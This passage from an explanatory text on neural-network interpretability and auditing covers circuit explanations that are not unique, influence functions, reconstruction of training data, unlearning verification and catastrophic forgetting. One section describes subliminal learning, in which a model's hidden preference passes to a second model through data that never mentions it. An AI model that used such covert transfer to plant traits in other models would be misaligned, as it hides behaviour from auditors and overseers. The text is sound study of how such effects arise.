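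A second experiment used a 12-layer model and two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 parts and could delete those specific to either completion with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the write directions within two pairs of parts. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", including in natural code. The swap is stronger evidence than the deletions because training never rewarded parts for working after a swap.

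The targeted method would suit the pneumonia team's problem better than a search for one suspected pattern, because an auditor could supply the records of pregnant patients without knowing what the network had learned about them. Someone would still have to think of checking pregnant patients, and the answer depends on what else is in the target set. On the two Python lines, the targeted method found 77 parts in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition used 1,708. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute part of the gap to merging. If two mechanisms always act together on the chosen inputs, the method may combine them into one part. A set containing only pregnant patients who received fast treatment could therefore hide whether the network uses the pregnancy or the fast treatment.

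### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

None of these tests shows that a decomposition is the only good one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standard of validity. To find out whether only one explanation meets the usual standards, they trained feedforward networks small enough to check every candidate.

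Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They searched it in two ways, both common in interpretability research.

The circuit-first search lists every subnetwork and runs each one in isolation. A subnetwork that gives the right answer on all the validation data counts as a perfect circuit. The search then labels each unit in the circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and accepts a set of labels only if those in one layer correctly determine those in the next.

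The algorithm-first search begins with a logical formula for XOR and looks for groups of units that could hold its intermediate values. To test a mapping by intervention, the analyst copies activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, makes the corresponding change in the formula, and checks whether the network's output still agrees with the formula's. A mapping is perfect if they agree every time.

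The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas. Both fitted the network perfectly, and together they had 159 perfect mappings, not counting those that a broader mapping already covered.

An analyst can label the same hidden unit in more than one way. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if the analyst puts the cut-off between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. If two other units in the layer already supply OR and AND, the next layer receives both functions whichever label the analyst picks, so both labels pass the test.

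Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect mapping. The circuit-first totals are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time.

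In networks with three units per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of logic gates learned at once rose from one to four, and then levelled off. This makes sense, since a network that has to learn more tasks has less spare capacity for alternatives. The result offers some hope for large models, which learn many tasks, although they also have far more units.

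Méloux and colleagues also trained a network closer to a practical classifier, to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. It had two layers of 128 units followed by three layers of three units. The small final section alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can combine with each of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if its earlier layers have at least one.

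These totals may overstate the disagreement that matters to an auditor. The researchers count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that have very little effect. But the two XOR formulas describe different intermediate steps, and by the usual standard the network implements both.

### What a second analyst would report

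Large networks are too big to search exhaustively, so the practical question is how often reasonable analysts would disagree. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked this about documents that a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs". Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system", along with the main elements of the decision.

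Mahale used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and a well-studied task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Finding a circuit for this task involves many choices, such as how to switch off a connection, how to score the damage and how large a circuit to keep. Mahale examined seven of these choices, drew every option from published software, and fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

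The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether most of it lay in the model's early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread.

Two statements picked at random differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5 per cent) attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. These contradict each other, and a regulator who received both would have no obvious way to choose between them. Mahale proposes that a statement should be considered fit to file only if at least 80 per cent of defensible analyses agree on it, the most lenient of the paper's three thresholds.

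Agreeing on one choice in advance helped only a little. With the same measure of damage, the most influential of the seven choices, 59.4 per cent of pairs still differed. A comparison with random circuits of matching sizes shows that circuit size mattered more.

| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits that disagree | Random circuits that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
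| Same size, statement gives layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones agree more often than random ones. They agree less often in the top row because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model, so all such circuits produce the same statement. The discovered circuits carry information about the model, though on this evidence not enough to support a filing.

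The headline figure probably overstates how often two careful analysts would disagree. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and Mahale reports that accuracy rose with size, from 51 per cent to 95 per cent. Few analysts would accept a circuit that got nearly half the examples wrong. More than half the combinations produced no circuit, and about half of the rest used the same measure of damage. But even among circuits with 2,000 connections, 57 per cent of pairs differed.

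The study covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned to replicate it on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so by August 2026. The quoted parts of the Act don't mention circuits, and a provider could presumably describe a system's general logic through its inputs, design and training. The study is therefore mainly relevant to what circuit analysis could add to such a description.

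### Whether one explanation is enough

One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motion using different quantities but make identical predictions. They accept that an explanation might be good enough if it predicts what a network will do and lets people control it. The numpy and pandas parts meet that standard, even if another set would have worked equally well.

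This argument is persuasive for a known fault. Doctors who wanted to remove the asthma pattern would need an edit that worked without changing other predictions, and they could test both. The argument is less persuasive for the record of content, which is meant to find patterns that nobody has thought to test. An explanation can predict well on the available patients but omit a mechanism that matters only for rare ones.

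Control can also be misleading when a network has several ways to produce the same answer. In a November 2026 study, Yavuz asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the main character changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Similar swaps worked for most of the questions in three small language models, while swapping the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

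Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. In one model, four neurons were enough to make Simba the preferred answer, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. Yavuz found separate subsets that could each change the answer in 13 of 15 cases where the model had been fairly unsure, but in only 4 of 13 where it had been confident. This contrast is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

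A successful intervention therefore shows that a group of neurons can change the answer, but not that the model depends on that group. The effects carried over to rephrased questions and were much weaker on unrelated ones, so the groups were not arbitrary. But the study is small, with at most 11 questions per model, and the search for alternatives covered only the 12 neurons already selected, so there may be others elsewhere.

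### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Another reply is that two circuits can look different and do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence of unrelated words. The researchers varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits.

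Circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but a circuit found with one kind of word generally worked on the other. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of a full circuit's performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common words also made little difference. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different circuits too, so much of the variation came from the search itself.

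To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the rules relied on different components and found that the tests distinguished between them. They also warn that a common scoring shortcut can make a circuit's accuracy appear up to 85 percentage points higher. The shortcut keeps all the outgoing connections of a component in the circuit, instead of only those the search selected.

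Mahale considered this reply and rejected it for GPT-2 small, because pairs of circuits agreed on which examples to get right barely more often than chance. This rebuttal is weak where the circuits themselves perform at about 50 per cent. The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one search method, with one setting for each model, and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method and its settings. One careful procedure may well keep sampling the same mechanism while different procedures lead to different statements about it.

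If so, an auditor should run a search several times and report the connections that keep appearing, as Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest. Repeating the search would remove much of the noise within one procedure, but it would not settle the disagreement between the two XOR formulas, because even an agreed set of connections can have more than one interpretation.

### Stricter tests

The remaining option is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account because it has one extra unit. They consider it more promising to require a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out.

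The third requirement of parameter decomposition is a rule of this kind, and the toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows its effect. Its six components, combined by XOR, are one copy of x2, two of x1, two of x1 XOR x2 and a constant zero. Suppose x1 is on and x2 is off. A short explanation would keep the copy of x2 and drop the other five components, whose outputs cancel. But deleting only one copy of x1 reverses the output, so that copy can't be removed safely. The same is true of the other copy and of both components that compute x1 XOR x2. The rule therefore rejects the short explanations and leaves a single smallest explanation for this input, consisting of all four cancelling components.

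Explanations get longer under such a rule. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the parts that predict a closing angle bracket in a short mathematical expression. Fourteen parts were enough when all the others were removed together, but that set failed completely under the adversarial search. For a similar prediction two tokens earlier in the same expression, a search that included adversarial removals kept 162 parts.

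The rule still allows several answers when components duplicate each other. If either of two components is enough to produce the output, an analyst can keep one and call the other removable, or do the reverse, and both explanations satisfy the rule. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed this by training a small transformer to copy a number in two separate layers, either of which was enough alone. Their method missed many of the duplicate parts, and there were preliminary signs of the same fault in the CSS results. A hospital that deleted every part it had found for the asthma pattern could then discover that a duplicate remained in the catch-all.

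Repeated runs suggest that the stricter rule has not yet produced a unique decomposition of a language model either. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model twice with different random seeds and matched each part to its closest counterpart, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical directions. The average was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for whole parts, compared with 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01 for untrained parts. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations scored 0.81, but a method could also be consistent because it repeats the same mistake. The targeted method gave more consistent results on the two Python lines, as expected for a much narrower task.

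Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. Neural networks may learn well because many settings of the weights work, and the same flexibility could allow many equally faithful sets of parts. They suggest that the parts might also be useful for studying training, not only the finished model. Each training update changes the weights, so an analyst could describe it as strengthening some parts, weakening others or creating new ones, and perhaps see what the network learned from it. They leave this to future work.

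## Tracing the weights back to the training data

Even a correct list of a network's mechanisms would not show which training examples produced them. The update rule explains why the weights contain no such record of origin. Adding up every update from the first step to the last gives

w(T) = w(0) − η [g(0) + g(1) + … + g(T−1)]

The final weights are the starting weights minus the scaled sum of all the gradients, and each gradient is an average over a minibatch. The weights file stores only the total, and many different sets of gradients add up to the same total.

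### Different data, same weights

The smallest possible model has one weight w and outputs wx for an input x. With half the squared error as the loss, ½(wx − d)², where d is the target, the slope for one example is (wx − d)x. If a batch contains two examples with input 1 and targets 1 and 3, their slopes are w − 1 and w − 3, which average to w − 2. A single example with input 1 and target 2 also has the slope w − 2.

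The slopes are equal at every value of w, so the two training sets produce the same update at every step. Starting from 0 with η = 0.5, both runs pass through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on the way to 2. Someone with a complete list of the intermediate weights still could not tell which set was used, or rule out a pair of examples with targets −10 and 14. The final losses differ (0.5 for the pair, zero for the single example), but nobody can calculate them without the data.

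When a linear model is trained with squared error on all its examples at once, the data affect training only through the average products of inputs with each other and with the targets. For a linear model with the pneumonia study's 63 inputs, about 2,000 of these averages determine how the weights change throughout training, whether the data come from a hundred patients or a hundred thousand. Networks with hidden layers have no such short summary in general, so it is harder to construct different datasets that produce exactly the same weights.

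A full record of the updates would not settle what each example contributed either. In the run with two examples, once w is close to 2, the example with target 1 pulls it down at every step and the example with target 3 pulls it up by the same amount. After 1,000 steps, the first has contributed −249 and the second +251. The weight is still 2, but both totals keep growing in magnitude as long as training continues. In a larger model, each example also changes the weights used to calculate later gradients, so part of its effect is recorded under other examples. Researchers therefore usually ask how the network would differ if it had been trained without a given example.

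### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again and comparing the results. Doing this for every patient in the pneumonia network's training data would take 9,847 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2026) gives the derivation.

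Give each example i an importance β_i, normally 1, so that the total loss is Σ β_i ℓ_i(w). At a minimum w*, the examples' gradients balance:

Σ β_i ∇ℓ_i(w*) = 0

If β_k changes slightly, w* has to move to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to β_k gives

∇ℓ_k(w*) + H × dw*/dβ_k = 0

Here H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each slope changes as each parameter moves. Solving for the movement of the weights, and multiplying by the gradient of some quantity φ, such as one patient's predicted risk, gives the influence of example k:

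dφ/dβ_k = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_k(w*)

Removing the example takes β_k from 1 to 0, so the estimated effect of removal is this number with its sign reversed.

In the one-weight model, w* is 2, H is 2 (each example adds 1), and the slope for the example with target 3 is −1. The formula estimates that removing this example would lower w by 0.5, to 1.5. The true value is 1, the target of the only example left. The estimate is wrong because removing the example also halves H, which the formula holds fixed. With 100 such examples, the estimated change in w would be only 1 per cent too small.

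The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that H has an inverse and that the change is small. Neural networks usually break the first two assumptions. Developers often stop training before it converges, and H has no inverse at a minimum if the weights can move in some direction without changing the loss, as they can when a ReLU unit is rescaled. The usual remedy, damping, adds a small number to the diagonal of H, which amounts to penalising any movement away from w*. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that, with such remedies, the calculation no longer estimates the effect of leaving an example out. The size of H is a further obstacle. It would have about 360,000 entries for the pneumonia network, but it has a trillion for a network with a million parameters.

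Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and computing the covariance between the loss on example k and the quantity φ across those samples. The influence is the negative of this covariance, −Cov(ℓ_k, φ). In retraining experiments, this method predicted the effects of changing the data about as well as the best existing approximations. But the influence depends on how far the samples may be from the trained weights, and Kreer and colleagues know of no rigorous way to choose that distance.

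Better approximations would not remove all disagreement between methods. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for them to compute the effects of changing the training data accurately. Their rankings of the training examples differed depending on whether they removed an example or increased its importance, and on whether they measured the loss on a test picture or the raw score for its class. An auditor who asks which patients made the network treat asthma as harmless must first decide which change in the data to consider and which change in the output to measure.

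Influence scores also depend on chance. For *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a feedforward network on MNIST digits twice, swapping only the order of two examples. Several standard methods gave the same image a high score when the network saw it early and a much lower one when it saw it later. Panda and colleagues propose calling an example influential only if the effect of removing it can be distinguished from the variation between runs. Even with this test, there may be no single ranking of examples by influence. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 per cent, while removing another raises it by 1 per cent, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but the first should matter more to a developer who trains once, and the second to one who keeps the best of many runs.

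### A test with known sources

Most evaluations of influence functions on language models don't check whether the top-ranked training examples contain what the model needed to learn. Sindlinger and colleagues checked this in 2026. They chose a pattern, then trained one model on text that included sentences containing it and another on the same text without those sentences. They kept only test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so those sentences were very probably responsible for the correct answers. They then tested whether the first model's influence scores identified those sentences.

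The models were GPT-2-style transformers trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of handling the Hessian. GradSim leaves it out and compares gradients directly, TrackStar replaces it with a covariance matrix of the gradients, and K-FAC approximates it layer by layer. The table shows the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern, for the largest models and the best method in each setting.

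| Pattern | Example | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | up to 86% |
| Question word order, and words that need a negative | Which girls ran? I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France | up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | Paris is in France | up to 26% |

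K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was the weakest throughout. A standard keyword search perfectly identified sentences with reflexive pronouns and matched the best influence method on word order in questions, but did worse in the other settings.

These rankings also relied on a comparison that an auditor often could not make, between each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and its influence on a nearly identical wrong one. For reflexives and words that need a negative, using the correct sentence alone was not enough.

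Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn which pronoun fits "boy". In the K-FAC rankings for facts on the Wikipedia model, sentences that mentioned only one of the two names took 66 per cent of the top places, and sentences that mentioned both took 19 per cent. This may be partly an error and partly a correct description of how the model learned. Removing the sentences that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned just one, lowered accuracy on the facts the text supported from 20.5 per cent to only 17.3 per cent, so the model evidently relied heavily on other sentences.

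The study used one random seed per model and scored a sample of about five million sentences, so the percentages are rough. It checked the influence scores by retraining with and without a group of examples, a method at least as useful to an auditor as the scores themselves. Retraining directly shows how those examples affect the network, and for a network of 600 weights it would now be quick. The pneumonia team could have retrained without pregnant patients and compared the two networks' predictions for them. Influence scores are more useful when nobody knows which group to leave out, though in this test they could only suggest candidates, not reliably identify the source.

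### Following the whole training run

Trajectory-based methods drop the assumption that training has reached a minimum. They go back to the step at which the network used an example and estimate how the effect of leaving it out would carry through to the end. If leaving out example k at step t shifts the weights by a small amount s, the next gradient changes by about Hs, so the next update turns s into (I − ηH)s, where I is the identity table, which leaves s unchanged. Repeating this for every later step gives

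final shift ≈ (I − ηH(T−1)) × … × (I − ηH(t+1)) × s

In the one-weight model, H for the averaged loss is 1 and η is 0.5, so each step halves the shift. After ten more steps, less than a thousandth of it remains. An example can therefore contribute a lot to the sum of updates early in training but have almost no lasting effect, because later training would have corrected for its absence. In a deep network, the factors vary from step to step, and some can enlarge a shift.

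Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that a mismatch in the update rule was a major source of error. Existing formulas assume the plain rule used here, but most modern training uses AdamW, which carries averages of past gradients forward and scales each weight's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the result of actually leaving an example out of one step and rerunning the rest. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. These are the results for a feedforward network trained on MNIST:

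| Learning rate | Formula for the plain rule | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| 0.0001 | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |

Using the right formula helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered more. The method uses a straight-line approximation for each training step, and the errors grow with the size of the steps and the number of steps that follow. At a learning rate of 0.001, a common default, even the corrected ranking was only weakly related to the true ranking. Computing the scores also requires a log of the training run, including the order of the batches, and the finished network does not contain this information.

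The path kernel also attributes a prediction to the training examples by following the whole run. Pedro Domingos introduced it in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). Write y(x) for the network's output on input x. As training changes the weights, y(x) changes in proportion to the overlap between its own gradient and the gradients of the outputs on the training examples. Adding up these changes over the whole run gives

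y(x) = b + Σ a_i K(x, x_i)

K(x, x_i) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x_i) dt

Here b is the output before training, and a_i reflects how strongly the loss pushed on the output for example i. The kernel K is large if the weight changes that raised the output on x_i also tended to raise it on x. In this form, the network resembles the nearest-neighbour method of the 1997 study, which based each prediction on stored patients, but the network's own gradients define similarity.

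This would be close to a record of origin, but it can't be recovered from the final weights alone, because the integral runs over the entire path the weights took and many paths can end at the same weights. Domingos's result is exact only for infinitely small steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for steps of ordinary size, but it requires the weights at every step. The contributions can also be hard to interpret. In the one-weight model, they would keep growing in opposite directions, like the −249 and +251 in the ledger.

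### Training images recovered from the weights

The weights can still hold traces of particular examples. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) trained feedforward networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units on 500 images each. One network separated odd digits from even ones, and the other vehicles from animals. They recovered dozens of the training images, with only slight noise, from the weights and the knowledge that pixel values lie in a fixed range.

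They relied on a theorem about ReLU networks that sort examples into two classes, with target d_i equal to 1 or −1. It holds for networks without biases after the first layer, and for a loss that keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. Once such a network classifies its training set well enough, the weights grow without limit under further training, but their direction settles down. In the limit, after rescaling, they satisfy

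w = Σ λ_i d_i ∇y(x_i)

No λ_i is negative, and λ_i is zero unless example i lies on the margin, meaning it is one of the examples the network classifies least confidently. Like the sum of updates, this is a sum over training examples, but it is far more informative because every gradient in it uses the final weights, which are known. The only unknowns are the examples and their λ_i.

Each weight supplies one equation, and each input value in the training data is an unknown. The digit network had about 1.8 million weights, and its 500 training images had 392,000 pixels in total, so the equations outnumbered the unknowns by more than four to one. The pneumonia network had only 600 weights for some 620,000 input values, or about a thousand unknowns for each equation. The theorem also requires a network to classify all its training cases correctly, which the pneumonia network probably failed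 to do.

Haim and colleagues could expect to recover only examples on the margin, and their results agreed. Larger training sets made recovery harder. To find the successes among about 100,000 candidate images for each network, they compared the candidates with the real training set, which an auditor might not have. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that later work extended the method to more than two classes and to networks adapted from pretrained ones, but still only to a few thousand examples and mostly feedforward networks. *ImpMIA* applies the same equation to the easier problem of judging which candidates in a given pool were in the training set. A hospital, for example, could ask this about a list of its own patients.

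Counting equations also makes the problem look better determined than it is. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that many training sets can satisfy Haim and colleagues' equation equally well. As long as the same ReLU units stay active, the gradients in the equation change linearly with the input. Two examples on either side of a real one can therefore replace it if they split its λ_i in the right proportion, much as targets 1 and 3 replaced target 2 in the one-weight model. Similarly, two real examples that activate the same units can be merged into one that was not in the training set. If the training inputs leave some direction unused, such as a pixel that is always black, the false examples can lie arbitrarily far from the real ones.

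In practice, outside knowledge, such as the range of pixel values, rules out most of these alternatives. When Refael and colleagues started the reconstruction from weaker assumptions about that range, the reconstructed images were further from the real ones. They also conclude that longer training makes recovery less reliable, whereas Haim and colleagues found that it improved their images. The two groups assumed different amounts of prior knowledge, which may explain the conflict. Either way, a reconstructed image that looks like a plausible training example doesn't prove that the network trained on it.

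### Learning that the data do not show

Even with a complete copy of the training data, a person may not recognise what a network learned from it. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025 that they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The second model sometimes picked up the preference for cats.

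*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) summarises an earlier finding of a related effect in a small feedforward network. A teacher network learned to classify MNIST digits using ten outputs, one per digit, and also had three auxiliary outputs. A student network trained only to match the auxiliary outputs still classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. In a follow-up test in the 2026 paper, a student that could change only its biases stayed near 10 per cent, so the effect required changes to the weights.

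A shared starting point can explain part of this. Suppose the student begins with the weights the teacher had before training, and the teacher's training moved them by a small amount Δ. If J is the table of slopes of the auxiliary outputs, those outputs changed by about JΔ. The student's first step toward matching them is then ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's movement is

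Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Copying outputs that seem irrelevant therefore moves the student's weights partly in the direction the teacher took to learn digits. The argument covers only small changes, and the 2026 paper leaves a full account for feedforward networks to future work.

The experiment shows that a record of the training examples alone can be inadequate for an audit. An auditor who saw only three auxiliary numbers per input would not guess that the student was learning to recognise digits. The auditor would also need to know that another network had produced those numbers, and what that network had learned.

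### Proving that a network has unlearned something

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased, but a model trained on the data may still reflect them. Unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen training data no longer affect it. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch without those data. This takes a lot of computation for large models, though training separate networks on separate shards of the data reduces it. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to approximate the result of retraining. Its developers often judge it by how close the adjusted weights are to those of a retrained model.

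Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no inspection of the weights can prove that unlearning has happened. For example, the one-weight model has a weight of 2 after training on targets 1 and 3. If the person who supplied the second example asks for its deletion, retraining on the remaining example would change the weight to 1. But training on a single example with target 2, without the deleted example, would also give a weight of 2. If a model counts as unlearned whenever data without the deleted example could have produced its weights, the owner can comply with the request by doing nothing.

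Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the weights, so outsiders must be able to check that procedure. This seems right when a claim of unlearning rests on the weights alone. In the example, anyone who knew that the only remaining target was 1 could retrain the model, get 1 instead of 2, and see that the owner had not unlearned anything. The missing evidence is a trustworthy record of which data the owner used.

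### Training logs that others can recompute

An execution trace is such a record. It is a log of a training run that lists the successive weights and the batch of data used at each step. Jia and colleagues had earlier proposed using it as a proof-of-learning, evidence that someone really carried out the training they claim. A verifier takes the logged weights w(t) and batch B(t), recomputes the update and checks that

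|w(t+1) − recomputed w(t+1)| ≤ ε

The bars stand for the distance between the two lists of weights. The tolerance ε allows for the slightly different results that the same calculation can give on different computers.

The method was meant for disputes over ownership. A thief who copied only the final weights would have to invent an entire plausible training log, which should be about as hard as training the model. But an owner who wants to avoid unlearning has the genuine log and would only have to replace the batches that contain the deleted data. In the one-weight model, a log that lists target 2 in place of targets 1 and 3 passes every check with zero error.

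Thudi and colleagues also prove a more general result about two datasets from the same population. As batches grow, the chance that a batch from one dataset can match the update from a batch of the other, within any tolerance above zero, approaches 1. This happens because the average gradients of two large samples from one population are nearly equal. But the theorem concerns the limit of very large batches, and real training uses finite batches drawn from finite data.

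Two later groups argued that a careful verifier could detect such replacements, but they disagree about how much error to allow, as Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Baluta and colleagues had argued for allowing none, because recomputing with the original random seeds, software and hardware reproduces every step exactly, so any difference points to tampering. They proved that the existing methods of replacing batches could not achieve zero error.

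Suliman and colleagues consider this too strict when the original hardware is no longer available. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and graphics processors often set the order while running. The researchers measured this noise on four networks, including a feedforward one with 100 hidden units. At standard precision, the distance between the recomputed and original weights, taken over all the weights together, never exceeded about one millionth.

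Replacing every example in a batch produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest hardware error at standard precision and in one of the two lower-precision formats tested, and at least 100 times in the other. When only one example in a large batch changed, the error sometimes came close to the hardware noise, because the other examples dominated the average. But this error varied widely during training, and a false log would have to pass at every step where the deleted example had appeared.

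Setting the tolerance is still difficult. Suliman and colleagues measured noise of about 10⁻⁸ for a small image network on one type of processor, which would suggest a strict limit. A genuine log from a second type of processor could differ by 10⁻⁶ and fail. A looser limit would accept it but also leave more room for false logs. The storage and computation required depend on the size of the model. Saving the pneumonia network's weights after each of its 20,000 passes through the data would take only about 12 million numbers, while recomputing every step of a large language model's training may be impossible in practice.

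### How rare substitute data are

The experiments tested existing methods of replacing batches, so they do not rule out better ones. Suliman and colleagues therefore also asked when two different batches can have exactly the same gradient. For a batch of one, they prove that this cannot happen in a fully connected classifier with the usual loss if each label names a single class. Larger batches are different. If the network has n inputs and m units in its first hidden layer, and the batch has b examples, infinitely many other batches share its gradient whenever

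nb > m(n + b)

A classifier with the pneumonia network's 63 inputs and eight hidden units would meet this condition with any batch of ten or more patients. But the theorem allows the new inputs to take any values, so most of them would not describe possible patients. Pixel values in an image must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a yes-or-no entry in a medical record must be one or the other. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid substitutes may be computationally infeasible.

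Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, show that suitable substitutes occupy very little of the input space. They consider all the data points whose gradient lies within ε of a given one and bound the volume of that set. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume shrinks at least in proportion to ε. For a much wider class of models, under some conditions on the loss, the bound is proportional to

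ε^((n − r)/2)

where r depends on how the gradient varies with the data and is 2 for linear regression. With 63 inputs and r equal to 2, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of more than 10³⁰. A randomly drawn data point would almost never qualify, and Dixit and colleagues expect that points constructed to qualify would look unusual enough for statistical tests to catch.

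These bounds assume that data are spread smoothly over the input space, but real records often aren't. Two patients in the pneumonia data could have had the same entries for every finding and the same outcome. Either could then replace the other in a log without any error, and no statistical test would detect the replacement.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses both kinds of substitution with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner prove how the weights were computed without revealing the weights or the data. The owner commits in advance to a dataset, retrains without the deleted records, and proves that the new weights result from training on the remaining data. Publicly verifiable random numbers determine the batches, so the owner cannot pick convenient ones.

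Random batches do not help with duplicates, because any batch that contains the second copy reproduces the effect of the first. Wang and colleagues therefore also require the owner to prove how similar the updates from other records are to those from the deleted one, and they flag close matches for review. A match does not necessarily mean that the owner cheated, because another patient may really have had the same findings and outcome. The owner could then delete the first patient's record, retrain honestly and prove it, and the new network could still have learned the same pattern from the second patient.

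## How new training overwrites old patterns

Training a network on new data can unintentionally destroy much of what it has already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with simple addition. They trained a standard feedforward network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds of the new training, the network's accuracy on the old sums fell to 20 per cent. It was 1 per cent after ten rounds and zero after 15. In the early rounds, the network even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belong to both sets.

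McCloskey and Cohen also repeated a 1959 experiment on human memory with a neural network. In the original, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. The network lost almost all of the first pairs and tended to give the new adjectives instead. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training for longer on the first list, and freezing some of the weights, but none of this solved the problem.

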